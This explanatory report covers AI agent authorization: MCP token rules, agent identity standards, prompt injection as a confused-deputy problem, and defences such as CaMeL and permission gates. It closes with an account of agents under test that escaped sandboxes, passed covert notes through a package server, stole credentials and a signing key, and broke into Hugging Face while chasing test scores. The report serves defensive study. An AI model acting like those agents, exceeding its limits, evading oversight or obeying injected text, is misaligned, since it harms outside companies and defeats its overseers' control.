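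Delegation works for testing those faults as well as for ordinary use. The developer could get a token that names the intern as the subject and the developer's test as the actor, permits only reading, and expires when the test ends. The intern should know about the test, since the developer will still see her data. The server also has to refuse to make changes or issue new credentials during the test, even if the model requests them.

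The danger described here is an inference from View As and from what agents can do. BodySnatcher did not involve this kind of testing feature, but it does show that a company should not assume attackers cannot reach an undeployed agent.

### What MCP requires

An agent often reaches a service such as a calendar through an MCP server. The agent's software needs one token for the MCP server, and the MCP server needs another for the calendar. A developer may be tempted to use the same token for both to save work.

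*Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, requires the agent's software to specify which server it wants a token for. An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the server needs to contact another service, it must get a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons why MCP servers shouldn't forward clients' tokens to other services. The receiving service's log may attribute a request to the wrong source, making incidents harder to investigate. Per-program rate limits can stop working. Someone with a stolen token could extract data through an MCP server that doesn't validate tokens, and an attacker who compromised one service could reuse the tokens it received at others. In a related failure in 2023,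 Microsoft's mail system accepted tokens signed with a stolen consumer key.

The protocol has a separate rule for confused deputies. Some MCP servers connect many client programs to one outside service. The service may treat the MCP server as a single customer and keep a record that Bob has approved it. If a stranger's program then requests access through the same MCP server, the service may skip its approval screen because of that record. The stranger's program can then gain access to Bob's data, although Bob approved only a different program.

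This fits Hardy's description. The outside service correctly recognises the MCP server, but Bob's approval of one program is used to authorise another. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask Bob about each program separately and record his answers. Its approval page must name the program, list the permissions it requests and show where the resulting credentials will go. The latest version discourages the registration method that makes the attack possible, but servers that still support that method remain exposed.

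The July version of Model Context Protocol also removed built-in sessions. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now gives the agent a reference to it. The protocol forbids servers from treating possession of this reference as proof of identity, and recommends tying it to the user's account. In an object-capability system, by contrast, holding a reference gives permission. The stricter rule makes sense because these references are strings that somebody could copy or guess.

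Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the July version turns earlier confused-deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements". The text does set those requirements, but the protocol can't make every developer comply with them. Some protections also depend on the login service, which has to support tokens tied to a particular server. The rules recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them.

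Another gap is that the security rules require a separate token for the outside service but do not require that token to name both Bob and the agent. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, pointed to an open request for MCP to support token exchange on a user's behalf and criticized companies for improvising in the meantime. One developer might use delegation while another uses a shared service account, and both could follow the rule against passing tokens through.

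### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on agent identity since early 2026 but has not produced a finished standard. NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, released on 5 February 2026, mostly asks questions. It asks whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, and whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware or software, or to one organisation. It also asks how a company should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

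Whether an agent gets a new identity for each task or keeps a fixed one affects what an investigator can learn later. A new identity for each task makes it easy to isolate one job and cancel its access, but harder to notice that the same agent has misbehaved for months. A fixed identity does the reverse. A company could reasonably want both, with a permanent name for the agent and a temporary credential for each task.

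NIST wants to build a demonstration with commercially available products and publish a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a listing for a NIST talk, says that NIST's paper received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as planned.

In August, NIST used the responses to discuss poor identity practices in current agent systems. It described many of them as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with principles for designing systems that manage agents' identities.

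On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines describe how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens securely. They are not specific to agents, but every arrangement described above depends on tokens.

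*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the token exchange standard, addresses how tokens describe agents. McGuinness argues that existing standards supply the pieces, including the actor field, but no consistent way to use them across types of token. One company's token might therefore identify an agent in a form that another company's service does not understand. The draft would standardise how tokens identify agents and let a token specify the type of actor, so that a service could distinguish an agent from a human assistant. It was one person's proposal, dated 30 April 2026 and due to expire on 1 November, and had no official standing.

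### Whether the user wanted the action

All of this work helps establish who acted and for whom, but critics object that it does not ensure the user wanted the action. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from the authorization vendor Permit.io, argues that OAuth delegates access but that companies need further rules to decide whether to allow each action. Permit.io has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the objection is sound.

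Suppose Bob asks his scheduling agent to make room for a client meeting and gives it permission to change his calendar. The agent cancels his medical appointment, which he did not want. The token correctly identifies Bob and the agent, the permission covers the change, and the log is accurate. The record would look the same whether the agent had misunderstood him or followed an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation.

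Narrower permissions are only a partial fix. A token that let the agent add events but not delete them would have saved the appointment. But if the task sometimes requires a deletion, someone has to judge which deletions Bob would accept, and that is hard to express as a list of permissions.

Asking Bob to approve each change is more reliable if he reads the requests, but he probably won't read all of them if the agent asks twenty times a day. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. The request also has to reach Bob by a route that an impostor does not control. In BodySnatcher, the outsider could answer the agent's request for confirmation because it arrived in the same conversation.

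Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions told NIST they want logs to clearly separate human intent from what an agent did. A company could store Bob's original request next to each action, which would make the cancelled appointment easier to explain. This would not always settle who was at fault, because "make room" is ambiguous. The stored requests would also be more sensitive data to protect.

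The objection therefore supports adding controls to delegation rather than abandoning it. If the log names only Bob, he may have to prove that he did not cancel the appointment himself. If it also names the agent, the company at least knows to investigate that agent and can stop it without locking Bob out of his calendar.

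## Whether a language model can be kept from acting as a confused deputy, 2025 to 2026

A log that names both Bob and his scheduling agent can show that the agent cancelled his medical appointment, but not why. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation, it used Bob's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the invitation. Some security specialists think this weakness is inherent in language models and can never be fully removed, while others hope training can remove most of it.

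### Instructions and data in one stream

The pessimistic view has support at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, described the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025.

David C was correcting a comparison that web developers often make. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types part of a command into a form, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

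A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the system to approve the CV, and the model may follow that instruction.

Developers label parts of a model's input by source, such as the user or a tool. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker by the style of the text rather than by its label.

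On this argument, an agent is inherently a confused deputy. It holds its user's authority but also reads text from people who lack that authority, and nothing in its input reliably separates the user's instructions from that text. David C concludes that developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

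This shows that confusion is possible, but only measurement can show how often a model is confused. People also read their employer's instructions and strangers' letters with the same eyes, and most of them do not obey every letter.

### How far the comparison with Hardy's compiler goes

The programmers of Hardy's compiler could not specify which authority it should use. A model can fail before it even selects an authority, by misjudging whose wishes it is serving.

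Checking the user's permissions would have been enough in the earlier example of an employee who asked an agent for everyone's salary, but it might not protect Bob. Tymshare's engineers let programs "switch hats", or choose whose authority to use, before opening a file. If Bob's agent had to make the same choice, it might mistake the sentence in the invitation for Bob's own and use Bob's authority. The calendar service would then allow the cancellation, because Bob may cancel his own appointments.

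*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, which gives the salary example, applies the term "confused deputy" only when an authenticated user gets an agent to do something the user is not allowed to do. The writer of a hidden sentence is not a user, so the attack on Bob falls outside that definition, though it fits the four broader conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes two further differences from the operating-system case. An agent may refuse a request one day and carry it out the next, because its decisions depend on chance and on the wording of its input. Its authority also passes through several programs. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction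 that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The model misread the message, but an ordinary program could still have enforced the read-only limit.

### Training and filtering

The great advantage of training is that it leaves the agent free to do its work. A company can switch to a model that is harder to fool without rewriting its tools or restricting its users. The gains can be large, too. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 simulated attacks on each of five models. They used small teams of agents with no protection except the models' own training:

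| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.5 completed more of the ordinary tasks than any other model and resisted every attack, so a company using it could reasonably question whether it needs other defenses. The other low attack success rates are harder to interpret. Flash Lite failed most of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark's setting resembled an attack.

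Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to better ones. In a large public competition, attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through.

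Filters, which remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, have done worse against attacks designed to evade them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapted to each one. A filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, but let 28% of the adapted attacks succeed. Only 4.6% succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result depends heavily on the model the filter protects. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed.

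An attack's success also depends on how specific the user's request is. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user spelled out the action and its details, and 54% when the user left the action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In the vaguer case, hostile text can look like one more item on the list, so a filter that searches for text resembling an instruction has little to detect.

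### Permission limits

Limiting an agent's permissions works whatever causes the mistake, whether a stranger deceived the model, the model misunderstood its user, or somebody tampered with the model during training. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that common software for building agents applies these limits in the wrong place.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the details of each call against a rule before carrying it out. A payment tool may check that the model supplied an account number in the right format, but not that the company wants to pay that account. Developers can add such a check themselves.

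Mellafe Zuvic's own version, ScopeGate, compares each proposed payment with a list of approved accounts and a maximum amount. Hostile text can change the account the model proposes but not the list, as long as the list was written without using model output. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and 29 more from an attacker that learned from its refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by ScopeGate's author, and the first set exposed a bug that let an early version accept an amount that was not a number.

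Such a check is especially useful for companies that do not use the strongest models. In a related benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, cheaper models attempted unauthorised actions in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for flagship models, though some models in both groups had high rates.

Ma and colleagues provide outside evidence for permission limits. Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls to those its task needs, held the success rate of adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 7.7%, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by at most 7 percentage points, and few other defences in the study gave as much protection with so small a drop.

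David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to a person's level while it processes text from that person. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only tools that a stranger should be allowed to use. The rule is sound, but it prevents an email agent from doing much of what people want it to do.

Looser limits leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that hostile text can still lead an agent allowed to send email to include private data in a plausible message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an accidental gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for a network diagnostic command, so text hidden in a code file could lead it to leak a developer's keys.

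An agent's permissions are also hard to specify in advance. A phone app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent may get a different task every hour, and each one has to be translated into permissions. Some systems use a language model to do this, and any mistakes it makes become part of the permissions.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025, building on a design Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans, another reads, and an ordinary program enforces the rules between them. Suppose Alice asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and her meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

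1. The planning model reads Alice's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her files. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and email it.
2. An interpreter runs that program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself.
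4. The interpreter stores both answers and labels them as derived from the notes. The planning model never sees them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule, such as one that allows documents to go only to addresses Alice trusts. If it does not recognise Bob's address, it can ask her.

If an outsider adds a sentence to the notes telling the agent to delete Alice's files, the sentence may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step that deletes files. If the sentence instead gives a false address for Bob, the program would still run as planned and send the document to the wrong person. Willison's original design had this weakness. CaMeL's check before sending should catch the false address, unless Alice approves it without looking.

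CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that these capabilities record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks them when the program calls a tool. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which are unforgeable references.

CaMeL's designers did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Willison quotes their warning that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes other designs, by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, that also limit agents' freedom by deliberately preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

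### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Planning without seeing the data lowers an agent's completion rate even when no security rules apply. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without security rules on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to fix its plan before the data was available.

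The rules cost more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, trying each task three times. They compared it with Randori, an agent of their own:

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without rules | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
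| CaMeL with rules | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, rules always on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

CaMeL's rules stopped 5 attacks in 622 and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, but they may be more useful in practice than this result suggests. About two-thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack required an action that the planned program would never contain, so planning alone should defeat them. The rules deal with the rest, such as a false address for Bob, and an attacker who knew that a company used CaMeL would concentrate on those. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, though on four of their five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence.

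Randori suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. It first tests its program on a simulated account, so it can correct mistakes without reading hostile text. Its planning model can also "endorse" particular data in advance, which lets the program use a bill from an untrusted file to make a payment the user asked for. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points, so Randori's results do not differ reliably from those of CaMeL without rules, but its advantage over CaMeL with rules is much clearer.

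Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. If a secret determines whether a program changes a value, an unchanged value also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL labelled the value only when the program changed it. They used a proof-checking program to prove that Randori's interpreter handles labels correctly, which rules out this kind of mistake.

### Several agents, and agents that use screens

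CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but companies often use several together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all protected by CaMeL: one read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent. Because the messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, it followed a hostile sentence that had come from the database and sent private data to an outsider.

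They proved, under mild assumptions, that protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the safety of such a team if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their fix makes agents send instructions and data separately, much as websites do with database commands. In the 949-attack benchmark, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with the fix. On the maintenance tasks, the fix lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models.

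An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is a harder case, because its next click normally depends on what it sees. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance that covered many possible screens. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Hostile content could not add a step to the program, but it could still influence which planned step came next. For example, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to click an advertisement.

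CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It compares every path the program could take with rules about the whole job, such as a requirement to close any open incident ticket. If a path breaks a rule, the system returns that path so the planning model can try again. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### A debugging assistant that reads logs

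A company might give administrator access to an AI assistant and ask it to find out why customers cannot pay. The assistant then reads the server's logs, which record what outsiders send, including names typed into forms and the text of failed requests. A stranger can therefore add text to the logs without having an account. If the assistant follows instructions in that text, it uses the administrator's access to carry out the stranger's request and could leak anything the administrator can reach.

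A well-trained model would usually ignore instructions planted in a log, but strangers can write to the log as often as they like, so even a low failure rate matters. "Find the fault and fix it" is also the kind of vague request that Ma and colleagues found most dangerous, because the logs determine the action. That dependence on the logs also makes the request a poor fit for CaMeL, whose planning model would have to write the repair before anyone knew what was broken.

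Under David C's rule, the assistant should lose its administrator access while it reads strangers' text. Taken literally, the rule would stop it from reading the logs, because strangers aren't allowed to read them. In a workable version, a model without tools reads the logs and returns a diagnosis in a fixed form, such as the name of a failing service from a known list and a type of error. An engineer then chooses the repair. A free-text summary would be riskier if another agent read it, as the messaging agent did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment.

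CaMeLoT's approach looks useful for repairs that a program carries out. One of its example rules requires the incident response team's approval before a program isolates a machine from the network. If a program omits this step, the check can reject it before it does anything.

The separation slows repairs, and an engineer may have to get up at night to restart a server. Read-only access still carries some risk, because logs can contain credentials and an assistant that can send messages could leak them. David C recommends recording tool calls and investigating those that fail, since attackers usually need several attempts.

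### What object capabilities would prevent

Object capabilities would make such a separation easier to enforce. The company could give the log-reading model a reference that lets it read one service's log and nothing else. No sentence in that log could get the model to open the billing records, because the model would have no reference to them and could not make one from a file name.

The protection also holds when agents share work. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* explains, the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. In the invoice example, the finance agent could not have paid anyone if its only authority had been a read-only reference that came with the job.

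Capabilities offer less protection when an agent needs powerful ones to do its work. The programmers of Hardy's compiler could decide in advance which capability to use for each purpose. A model that can both restart a server and write a report chooses between those actions as it runs, and text in the log can influence the choice. If a stranger's text leads the model to classify a healthy server as failed, the model may restart it. The capability check would not prevent this, because the model holds a valid capability for restarting the server.

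In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a fraudulent request. Garby and colleagues regard this as the "semantic limit" of defences that track where data comes from. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop. Randori blocked the attack when it could not endorse data from files, but then it could not pay a legitimate bill from a file either.

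*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for enforcing rules outside the model, but acknowledges that enforcing a rule does not show that the rule captures what people intended. For example, a list of approved accounts like ScopeGate's would stop a payment to a stranger, but not the payment of an inflated bill from a real supplier if the amount was below the limit.

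## OpenAI's test environment and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

Limits enforced outside a model depend on the systems that enforce them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it kept them in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Agents running on two of the models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. They were trying to pass the test, and no person had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

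The agents started with very little authority of their own. Most of the authority they used belonged to a software package server, a service that prepared previews of uploaded data, and people whose credentials were already public.

### Why the test had fewer safeguards

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a particular vulnerability and has to write an attack that exploits it. A successful attack retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be and what safeguards it needs.

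OpenAI's products have classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. With these on, a low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had stopped it. OpenAI (2026) therefore ran the test without them and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. This is a sensible way to measure a capability, but the sandbox must then contain dangerous actions that the missing safeguards would normally prevent.

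The evaluations also lacked two protections available for customers' agents: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review riskier actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not change the score.

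One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend to release it. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to Sol.

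### A package server for isolated agents

An agent needs software libraries to write and test an attack, and programmers normally download these from public sites. OpenAI instead ran an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. The sandboxes therefore did not need their own internet connections, and installation was more reliable.

It also let agents without internet access reach a program that had it. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, many workloads (separate training and testing jobs) shared one credential for the server. Sharing was convenient because they all needed packages from the same place, but the credential did not identify which workload had made a request. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of models' network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address.

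The shared credential also let agents save files on the server. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began using this permission to leave notes for each other, so they first breached the isolation without exploiting any vulnerability. Later, agents got past the isolation altogether by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the server.

### From the first notes to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
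|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon found it and added their own |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed notes and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run became administrators of the server |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they let it continue |
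| 4–6 July | Agent activity brought the server down. OpenAI discovered the administrator access, rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and agents reached the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, until the company shut them out |
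| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |
| 5 August | OpenAI gave a public account at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs |

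The best chance to stop the agents early was an alert on 27 June that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package server both to exchange messages and to get further into the network. The on-call responders nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept it until the server failed a week later.

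OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know in early July that the messages existed or why they mattered. The team that had seen them in May evidently had not made the danger clear to the people who later dealt with the server. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July dealt with the flaw OpenAI had found. They deleted the old messages, blocked the route to administrator access and removed the shared credential. But the rebuilt server could still reach the internet and accepted some requests without a login. Agents used such requests to set up a new message board on 8 July.

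The research model had also been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, and wiping the server could not undo that training. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of the training to 11 June, based on OpenAI's conference talk. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the model's training runs went on, partly because probing sometimes earned a reward.

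### The preview service at Hugging Face

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a service processes it so that visitors can preview some rows without downloading the whole dataset. The service has to open files from strangers, much as LangSmith's trial feature had to run strangers' agents. The Hugging Face service ran as many copies of the same program, called "workers", inside the company's production infrastructure, and the workers had access to production credentials.

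Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its own files, including credentials. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the agents' message board. That afternoon, agents exploited a second flaw, which let a dataset run commands on a worker.

By the end, agents had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. One reason may be another shared credential, which gave its holder unrestricted rights over a cluster, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

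A preview service needs to read the uploaded file and store the result. This presumably requires some credentials, especially if the dataset is private, but they could be limited to one dataset at a time. A worker with only that access could have exposed much less, whatever a stranger's file made it do.

### Credentials that were already exposed

The agents uploaded their datasets using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users. The 14 tokens found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face and gave write access to their owners' accounts. Once an agent had posted them on the message board, the others did not have to search for them.

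Agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. In a separate update, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of wider damage to those services.

Hugging Face could search its public datasets for its own tokens and cancel any it finds, but OpenAI says an agent "reconstructed" these 14, which suggests a simple search might have missed them. Short token lifetimes would help, as they would have for the tokens in the browser recordings stolen from Okta.

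On 13 July the agents stole the package server's signing key, which let them create valid administrator credentials, as Storm-0558 had created tokens with Microsoft's key. They left an encrypted copy of the key and the means to decrypt it in an area of the server that did not require a login.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material during a separate evaluation and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. That day, agents also took control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool.

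OpenAI says these attacks on its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, although they triggered the alert that led to its discovery. They show that a stolen credential can remain valid after the agent that stole it is gone. Hugging Face cut off the attack on 13 July, but OpenAI did not yet know about the stolen key, which stayed valid for another six days.

### Reconciling the two companies' accounts

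Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which dates the actions to 9–13 July. OpenAI dates the start of the intrusion to 11 July.

The dates differ because Hugging Face's evidence came from the logs of a test application that agents had taken over on 9 July and used as a base. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put the application online, and Hugging Face recovered the logs while fighting off the attack. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' time inside Hugging Face's own systems at roughly two and a half days, which agrees with OpenAI's dates. The 17,600 actions therefore include some from before the break-in and probably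 leave out activity that did not go through the application.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face wrote about a single "agent", and from its side many of these agents would have appeared to come from the same place.

The companies also counted different kinds of loss. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read records connected with dataset searches. Hugging Face's count excludes the four repositories, which contained its own code, and the credentials that agents obtained for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform.

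Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no tampering with public models or datasets and found its published software clean. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to alter its code, which never reached production. These statements can both be true, but Dubach rightly warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a tampered release does not show that the agents lacked the access to make one.

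In its first statement, OpenAI gave its security team more credit than the dates justify. It said the team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI staff had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.

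#### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to get the flags from public information about ExploitGym, but they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended vulnerability.

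OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed days earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues probably have the better account of the motive, because they could read roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. In its August post, OpenAI also acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag. But Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the material. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

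### Whose authority the agents used

The package server and the preview service failed in similar ways, but the answers to the three questions are different:

| Question | Package server | Preview service |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | An agent under test, using the shared credential or, after the rebuild, no login | An agent using the exposed token of a Hugging Face user |
| Whose authority did the system use? | The server's own access to the internet | The worker's own access to its files and to production systems |
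| What got out? | Requests to outside sites, and messages between agents | Production credentials, then control of workers, private code and data |

The package server was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. OpenAI had deliberately allowed the agents to use it, so they were not impostors. The server used its own internet access to contact destinations the agents chose.

Giving each workload its own credential would have helped OpenAI identify the agents responsible and cut them off. It would not have prevented the misuse, because every agent involved was a legitimate user of the server. OpenAI needed to give the server less authority, which it could have done by loading approved packages in advance and removing the internet connection. Researchers would then have had to wait whenever they needed a new package. Agents might still have left notes on the server unless OpenAI had made it read-only.

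The main fault was that Hugging Face's service opened files on its own machine that it was allowed to read but the person uploading the dataset was not. Hugging Face also mistook the agents for its users, but an attacker with an ordinary account could probably have exploited this fault too. The exposed tokens still mattered in practice, since OpenAI found no sign that an agent had created an account. Once agents could run commands on the workers, they controlled the service directly, so it was no longer a confused deputy.

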